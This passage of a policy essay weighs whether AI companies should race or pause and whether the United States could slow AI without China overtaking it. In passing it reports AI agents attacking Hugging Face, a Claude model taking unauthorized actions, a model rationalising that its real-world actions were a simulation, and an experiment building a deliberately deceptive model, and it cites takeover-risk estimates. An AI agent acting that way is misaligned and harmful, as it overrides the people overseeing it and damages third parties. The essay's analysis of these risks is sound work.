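| Verification | Partly, since inspectors can count chips but not software | Possible for large projects now, harder later | Helps a country prove that it has stopped |
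| Private ownership | No | Weaker, since governments must also bind companies | Harder to impose at home |
| Copying and theft | Partly, but AI is much easier to copy | Harder to maintain once a dangerous model exists | Stronger if rivals depend on the leader's work |

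## Can a company justify building AI it thinks dangerous because rivals will build it anyway?

Some people who run AI companies say the technology could end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends building it anyway. He goes further than the replaceability argument by claiming that having Anthropic in the race makes everyone safer.

### The case for a careful company at the front

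In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Since many actors can build powerful AI, he writes, "the 'how' matters enormously". A company that builds carefully might change what the others do, but if it refuses to build, it leaves them to decide how to do it.

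Amodei calls this influence a Race to the Top. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people do.

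Anthropic's founders also had a research argument for building advanced models, which was that leading on safety required experimenting on them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes one such experiment in 2023, in which Anthropic scientists tried to build a deliberately deceptive version of their own model to find out whether ordinary training would remove the deception.

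In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter puts rough numbers on the choice. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly, and 60% if another company does. Let p be Anthropic's chance of getting there first if it stays in the race:

- chance of a good outcome if it stays in = 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p
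- chance of a good outcome if it drops out = 0.6

Staying in is better at any value of p above zero. But this leaves out both the good and the bad effects Anthropic might have on its rivals. Let t be the amount by which its example raises their chance of success, and h the amount by which its competition lowers everyone's chance, by making them all hurry. Staying in is then better when:

- 0.2p + t(1 − p) > h

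If Anthropic is 20 percentage points safer than its rivals, has an even chance of winning, and has no influence on them, it should stay in the race unless the extra haste adds more than 10 percentage points of risk. If its example makes rivals 5 points safer, that limit rises to 12.5 points. If Anthropic is only 5 points safer than its rivals and has no influence on them, the limit falls to 2.5 points.

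The argument therefore holds only if rivals would build dangerous AI about as soon without Anthropic, Anthropic is safer than they are, and its presence doesn't speed them up much. Amodei also promises to stop if the danger proves too great.

### How well the premises hold up

Rivals seem to be close. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It is less clear how many are close. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks it will be hard for anyone else to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. A commenter on *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* doubts that Elon Musk's xAI is close to the leaders, reasoning that a company that close wouldn't sell much of its computing power to Anthropic.

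This evidence shows how fast rivals move while Anthropic is racing them (r1 in the decision rule), but the premise is about how fast they would move without it (r0). If only two companies are in front, each one's excuse for building is mostly the other, so an agreement between them could slow the whole field until another company caught up.

The evidence that Anthropic is safer than its rivals is mixed. In September 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to match more capable models with stronger safeguards, and other leading companies then published their own. That is probably the best evidence for the Race to the Top. OpenAI's agents, not Anthropic's, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but Amodei admits that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic explained that its Mythos 5 model had used "motivated reasoning"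 to keep believing it was in a simulation when its actions were affecting the real world.

Those incidents resemble the laboratory leaks in Case B, and they make it harder to believe in a gap as large as 20 points. Like the two countries in Case A, companies that each think they are the most careful can't all be right.

Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it works to some extent from behind. Zvi Mowshowitz responds to the footnote in his newsletter, thezvi, arguing that if a company can pull others upwards from second place, it has less need to be first. He also says that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top.

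One reply is that the others would have raced anyway, and that Anthropic has sometimes given up part of its lead. It held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei says it probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. But a company can still use a finished model for research while keeping it off the market. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, via WSOC-TV). Nobody has measured how much slower its rivals would have been without Anthropic to chase, so h could be small or large enough to defeat the argument.

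### Would the company stop?

Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did.

A deeper difficulty is that the argument for building gives a company little reason to stop as the danger rises. Suppose the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds the AI first falls from 80% to 30%, and the chance if a rival does falls from 60% to 10%. Staying in the race still improves the odds by 0.2p, as before. The company would be working on something with a 70% chance of disaster, and by its own reasoning it should continue, because the alternative is worse. This reasoning favours stopping only if the company's advantage over its rivals nearly disappears, or if its presence speeds them up enough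 to cancel that advantage.

A company that intends to stop at some level of danger therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop, and has to keep the rule even when its rivals don't. This doesn't make Amodei's promise insincere.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to holding a model back if tests showed dangerous capabilities and the necessary safeguards weren't ready, but the company could rewrite the policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

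Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends this kind of revision. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so he thinks companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them as they learn, much as they do with their products. This is a good reason to change a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a poor reason to weaken a promise to stop, because such a promise is only worth having if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business.

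Both leading companies have since made some of their rules conditional on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that it had dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

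These conditions are reasonable for a single company, as they would be for a player in a stag hunt, but they work poorly when every company adopts them. If three companies each promise to pause only if they have a significant lead, at most one of them will ever have to pause. In a close race none of them will, even though that is when the leader takes the least care in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

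### From an open letter to a pause

In 2026 the companies began asking for a way to slow down together. In June, The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed an international body that could slow development when necessary. A few days earlier, Anthropic had called for the option to pause.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support the international development of mechanisms that could slow the most advanced AI if necessary. Inc. Russia counted 1,178 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves backed the letter. The companies now use "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced capabilities without ending development.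 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the hard part was finding a mechanism that didn't shut out smaller competitors or look like collusion between the big ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic then each paused some of their work after their own agents misbehaved. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* noted that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped using some training environments while it improved its monitoring, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

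Fortune reported that some people in the industry credited the letter for these pauses. One of them, Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, added that the companies should pause "proactively" next time. The incidents themselves are a simpler explanation for the pauses.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei said that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

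He proposed three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly the access employees have. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits, and finally try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies might only hold back releases. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it has since said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

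The promise about evaluators proved hard to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI both at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described OpenAI's matching step as a promise.

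METR's position also weakens the argument that safety researchers need to work for a company that builds frontier models. METR's staff can study these models from the inside without building them, as long as a company gives them access.

### What Anthropic's delays buy

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks and could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. He also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. He recommended that the law require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

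In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI could automate research.

| Measure | What it would delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later, with research continuing | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
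| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

A six-week delay would gain only two or three days because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use what they learn when training starts. The 14-day wait applies to each new frontier model, so its effect accumulates. Without the wait, a new model could start helping to build its successor immediately.

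These are medians from wide distributions. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it covers every small improvement. Although he favours a much stronger policy, an immediate pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China, he calls Anthropic's 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice.

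Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. But if Lifland is roughly right, Anthropic has lost only a few days of its lead in dangerous capabilities, and most of the cost is commercial, because it sells a new product later.

The delay has purposes besides gaining time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and is moving over 100 more. If this work makes its models harder to steal or easier to control, the delay could be worth more than two or three days.

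### Who can check, and who profits?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it had recently delayed pretraining a model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably did happen, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that an employee would expose a fake pause.

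Both replies are reasonable, but they address whether the date changed, not whether changing it was a sacrifice. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. METR's staff may be able to find out. The 14-day rule is harder to check because someone has to separate safety research from capabilities research, and the two overlap.

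The other complaint is about money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused. The company had also released new models three weeks earlier.

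Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing modelled on aircraft regulation, with a government power to block unsafe models. He now wants officials to be able to block training as well. A company can profit from a good policy, so its motives don't settle whether the policy it proposes is good.

They matter more for what rivals can learn from the delay. An insincere company could also have announced a six-week delay, carried on with its research and enjoyed the good publicity, just as it could have made the small gestures in the signalling example. Anthropic's rivals therefore can't learn much about its intentions from the announcement, even if Anthropic is sincere. Holding Mythos back for four months was a better signal, because it seems to have cost more.

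### Are the companies following each other?

OpenAI and Anthropic made several of these statements close together. OpenAI proposed a way to slow development days after Anthropic did, promised embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, and published its own essay on 30 November, within hours of Amodei's. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they wrote OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of the future.

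The promise about evaluators is the clearest case of one company following another. Anthropic made it first, without conditions, and its main rival publicly agreed to match a specific step, as the Race to the Top predicts. But letting evaluators in doesn't require a company to slow down, so the step was fairly easy to match.

The training pauses were a bigger sacrifice, but they are weaker evidence of reciprocity. Each company paused after finding problems with its own agents, and might have paused even if the other had carried on. The tactical weapons cuts of 1991 raise the same difficulty. Even the two November essays may be partly a coincidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says that OpenAI's chief scientist had presented part of its plan, a way of comparing models by how well they predict text, eight days earlier. OpenAI's plan relies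 on agreement between laboratories and doesn't name anyone to verify it, while Amodei wants binding law.

It would be better evidence if a company delayed a training run because a rival had delayed one, without having had an incident of its own. Anthropic's delay gives OpenAI a chance to do that, but OpenAI can't easily tell how much Anthropic has slowed. In its November essay, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. Until the companies can observe each other's training, they can't reliably match each other's restraint, only their announcements.

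## What would happen if the United States slowed AI without China?

Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so they might slow down if American companies did, even if their government didn't want them to. The case for the United States slowing down alone depends largely on how much they would slow, since the most common objection is that China would carry on and take the lead.

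### How far behind is China?

Every model at the frontier of AI since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A late-2026 ChinaTalk analysis adds about two months to Epoch AI's estimate, which is based on release dates, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

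People disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is closing. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller change, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It found that the best downloadable Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The trend may have reversed by November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could grow to nine months because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

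Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less hardware. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank whose figures ChinaTalk uses, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training on American models' answers:

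- lead from computing power − time recovered by copying = actual lead
- 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

The result is close to the gap that Epoch AI measured, which is mildly reassuring. But there is little evidence on distillation, and IFP relied partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model. A developer copying a rival's model usually can't see all of that model's reasoning, so its own model may improve less.

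The figure of 16 is also open to question. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five. If each doubling of the ratio adds as many months as in IFP's estimate, a ratio of five gives a lead of only about eight months. Copying would then have saved Chinese labs about one month instead of 6.5, and they would depend much less on American progress. The Federal Reserve compared whole countries, while IFP compared the leading labs. IFP's ratio is probably the better guide to who can train the best model, but the result depends so much on which ratio is used that 6.5 months is only a rough estimate.

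### Why Chinese developers might slow down too

Distillation is only one way to learn from whoever is in front. ChinaTalk points out that the specialised data and training exercises American labs buy at a premium often sell for much less some months later. Researchers also publish ideas and talk at parties, and spies steal secrets. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

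American companies also influence what Chinese companies attempt. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

If American labs made fewer advances, Chinese labs would have less to learn from in all these ways. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts slower Chinese progress as a benefit of regulating American companies.

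Chinese labs wouldn't slow down immediately, though, because they would still have several months of American progress to copy. scaling01 distinguishes two gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Most estimates measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. It matters more to a country thinking of stopping, but nobody can measure it in advance.

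IFP's figures suggest, as a rough guess, that American companies could stop improving their models completely for about a year before China overtook the United States. If Chinese computing power kept growing as before, Chinese labs could catch up in about 6.5 months by copying the last American models. They would then have nothing left to copy, and their own computing power would take them past those models only about 13 months after the American companies stopped.

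That is probably the optimistic end of the range, because it assumes that copying never helps a lab go further than the model it copies. Chinese labs might build quickly on what they had learned, or use their improved models to speed up their research. In that case, they could take the lead soon after catching up.

### Cutting computing power

A complete stop is the extreme case. A milder policy would limit how much computing power American companies can use to improve their models.

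Sixteen is four doublings, so if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Halving American computing power would reduce the advantage from 16 to eight and the lead by 3.25 months. How much of the *actual* lead this costs depends on whether Chinese labs can still recover 6.5 months by copying, or always recover about half of whatever lead there is:

| Computing power that American labs keep | Lead without any copying | Lead if copying recovers up to 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
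|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 3.25 months | None | 1.6 months |

ChinaTalk likewise concludes that restrictions of this kind would eliminate a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. The table shows why the size of the cut matters. Its figures rest on the assumptions that every doubling is worth the same, that the limit reduces all the work that improves models equally, and that Chinese computing power doesn't change in response.

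Others think computing power matters more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At 7.2 months, halving computing power could erase the whole lead.

These figures are for a one-time cut. If the government instead froze American computing power while China's doubled every year, the United States would lose another 3.25 months of its advantage each year.

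One of the AI Futures Project's options goes well beyond halving. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies would have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5% for improving AI, and the project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5%. If a company had been spending half its computing power on improving AI, this fivefold cut would set it back about 7.5 months. That is more than the current US lead, so a government that adopted this option without China would have to be fairly sure that Chinese labs were slowing too.

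### Delaying releases

The government could also let companies keep improving their models but require them to test each one for longer before selling it. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true gap between American and Chinese models and might widen it. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to copy them.

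This threatens the US lead over China less because it doesn't slow American research. But that also means it does little to prevent loss of control of AI, since a company could keep using unreleased models to build their successors.

The AI Futures Project suggests nearly the opposite. Companies would wait nine months before using a new model to help with AI research, much longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company might then sell a model to the public before its own researchers could use it. This targets the danger much better, but Chinese labs could start learning from the new model while its makers were still waiting.

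### Could China overtake anyway?

The best reason to doubt these calculations is that Chinese companies innovate as well as copy. DeepSeek developed a widely admired method of making models run more efficiently, and in 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, became the first Chinese model to top a well-known ranking of coding models. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by the papers at the field's main conference.

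ChinaTalk accepts that China has produced important innovations but cites an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that labs with little computing power have no reason to discover more of them than labs with a lot. If anything, labs with more computing power should discover more, since they can run more experiments. American labs also learn from Chinese ones.

Relying on American models may hold Chinese labs back in the long run. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid angering the White House. But Zhang also said, according to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, that copying could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead.

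If Zhang is right, an American slowdown might push Chinese companies towards more original work by leaving them less to copy. This would matter little in a six-month pause, but a pause of several years would give them time to change how they do research. It would also give China time to make better chips. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2025 that China expected to need ten years to catch up in chip production.

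### Is the lead long enough to make AI safe?

Even if the United States could use its whole seven-month lead for caution without falling behind, that might not achieve much. Seven months is less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, because researchers aren't close to knowing how to make superintelligence share human aims.

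A shorter delay could still be worthwhile. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with made-up numbers. In its example, racing at full speed brings a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China lowers this to about 40%.

Suppose that racing guarantees an American victory, and that a Chinese victory would be as bad as an AI takeover. Racing then gives a 25% chance of a good outcome. If s is the chance that China overtakes during the slowdown, slowing down gives:

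- chance of a good outcome = 60% × (1 − s)

This is more than 25% whenever s is below about 58%. A person who accepts these figures should want to slow down even if China has an even chance of overtaking. But if slowing down would lower the risk from 10% to just 5%, it is worthwhile only if s is below about 5%. Two people could agree about China and still disagree about a slowdown because one of them thinks AI is much more dangerous.

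### Pause first, or get further ahead first?

Lifland's plan has three steps:

1. The United States pauses research that makes AI more capable as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. Only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, the United States resumes as slowly as it can without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

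As in Osgood's plan, the first step doesn't depend on the rival, but the later ones do.

The weakness of a US pause for negotiations is that China would be catching up in the meantime, so it could gain by dragging out the talks. The nuclear test ban took five years to negotiate. If AI talks collapsed after six months, the United States might have almost none of the lead that would let it proceed carefully. It would still have far more chips, so it could probably get ahead again, but only by hurrying at the stage when Lifland wants it to go slowly.

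Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the US government to keep restricting chip exports even while it seeks coordination with China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so they should make their lead as large as possible.

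In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP also support widening the US lead over China, which they say would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. They aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the government to be ready to slow it.

Qian doubts that the lead will ever seem large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer, and in practice they always wanted more. She attributes this partly to anxiety about China's strengths in other areas, many of which do little to advance frontier AI. This is a serious problem for Amodei's position, because a government that won't slow down until it feels safe will keep finding reasons to wait unless it says in advance what lead would be enough.

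Trump administration officials have mostly opposed a slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "really, every month counts". In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Sacks may be right that the lead is short, but a month's delay in the United States shortens it by a full month only if Chinese labs keep going at the same speed.

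### What chip controls do to the message

Restrictions on chips could offset part of the lead the United States would lose by slowing down. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports IFP forecasts suggesting that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this kind of renting. If American officials closed off both sources completely and China couldn't replace them, China would have about 40% less computing power. At 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, this would add about 2.4 months to the American lead, roughly three-quarters of what the United States would lose by halving its own computing power.

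But the same restrictions make it harder for a slowdown to earn China's trust. China's Commerce Ministry said that the new rules violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. Even before that, a memo from Fudan University in Shanghai described the American campaign against distillation as an effort to keep AI access and competition aligned with American interests. The accusation of containment is common enough that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, publicly denied it on 1 December. In The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), he says that Washington wants "strategic stability", though it also insists on a favourable balance of power in the region.

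A modest slowdown would also be as hard for Beijing to interpret as the small arms gestures described earlier. A United States that feared AI might slow down by a few months and tighten its chip controls to protect its lead, but so might one that only wanted to dominate, since it would stay ahead. Amodei's plan keeps the American lead, which makes it fairly safe but a poor way to convince Beijing that the United States is acting out of fear of AI.

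A full pause would be more convincing because it would put the lead at risk. Even so, a suspicious government might think the Americans were stopping while they were ahead, and would need a way to check that they had stopped. The United States could offer to relax some chip controls in return for limits on training that inspectors could verify. This would give China a reason to agree, but if the extra chips doubled China's computing power, the American lead would shrink by another 3.25 months.

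China's leaders also may not share the fear that would make them want an agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten in 2025, they didn't really believe in superintelligence and planned to follow closely while putting weaker AI into factories and weapons. If so, they might not rush to overtake the United States during a pause, but they would have little reason to give anything up either.

### Talks since September 2026

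*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks that September. Before those talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged both sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

Xi Jinping then visited Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides agreed to hold further talks by November, and that the White House called these talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but didn't confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the term.

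In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

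Bessent said in a November speech that a new AI dialogue between the United States and China had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release.

Later that month Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed AI should never launch major military operations without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Trump also said both leaders want AI regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

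None of these understandings limits how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said the military one wouldn't affect their competition. But the governments have kept talking despite the new chip rules. On 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on several minerals used to make chips and military equipment. In early December Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year, at the G20 summit in Florida.

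### How to tell whether China is responding

During an American pause, the gap between the two countries would shrink even if Chinese progress fell by half, because American models would not be improving. The gap would therefore be a misleading measure of China's response. A better measure would be how fast Chinese models were improving compared with before the pause. Outsiders could currently measure this fairly easily, because most Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download. But a company that stopped publishing might appear to have slowed down when it was only keeping its work secret.

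Slower progress in China also wouldn't prove that Beijing had chosen restraint. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. Stronger evidence would be a step that shortages couldn't explain, such as a Chinese limit on large training runs, or companies leaving available chips unused and letting evaluators confirm it. The evidence would be stronger still if China took such a step soon after the United States took the same one.

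The American campaign against distillation tests how much China depends on copying, without anyone having to pause. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut data harvesting from its models by 90–99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. If IFP is right and the measures keep working, the gap should grow from about seven months towards 13. If it stays near seven, Chinese labs have either got around the measures or never needed American models as much as IFP thinks. A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because the chip rules changed at about the same time.

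All this evidence would arrive slowly compared with the length of the lead. Developers launch new models only every few weeks or months, as scaling01 notes, so three months without a major Chinese release would prove very little. By then, the United States could have lost about half its lead if it had stopped completely.
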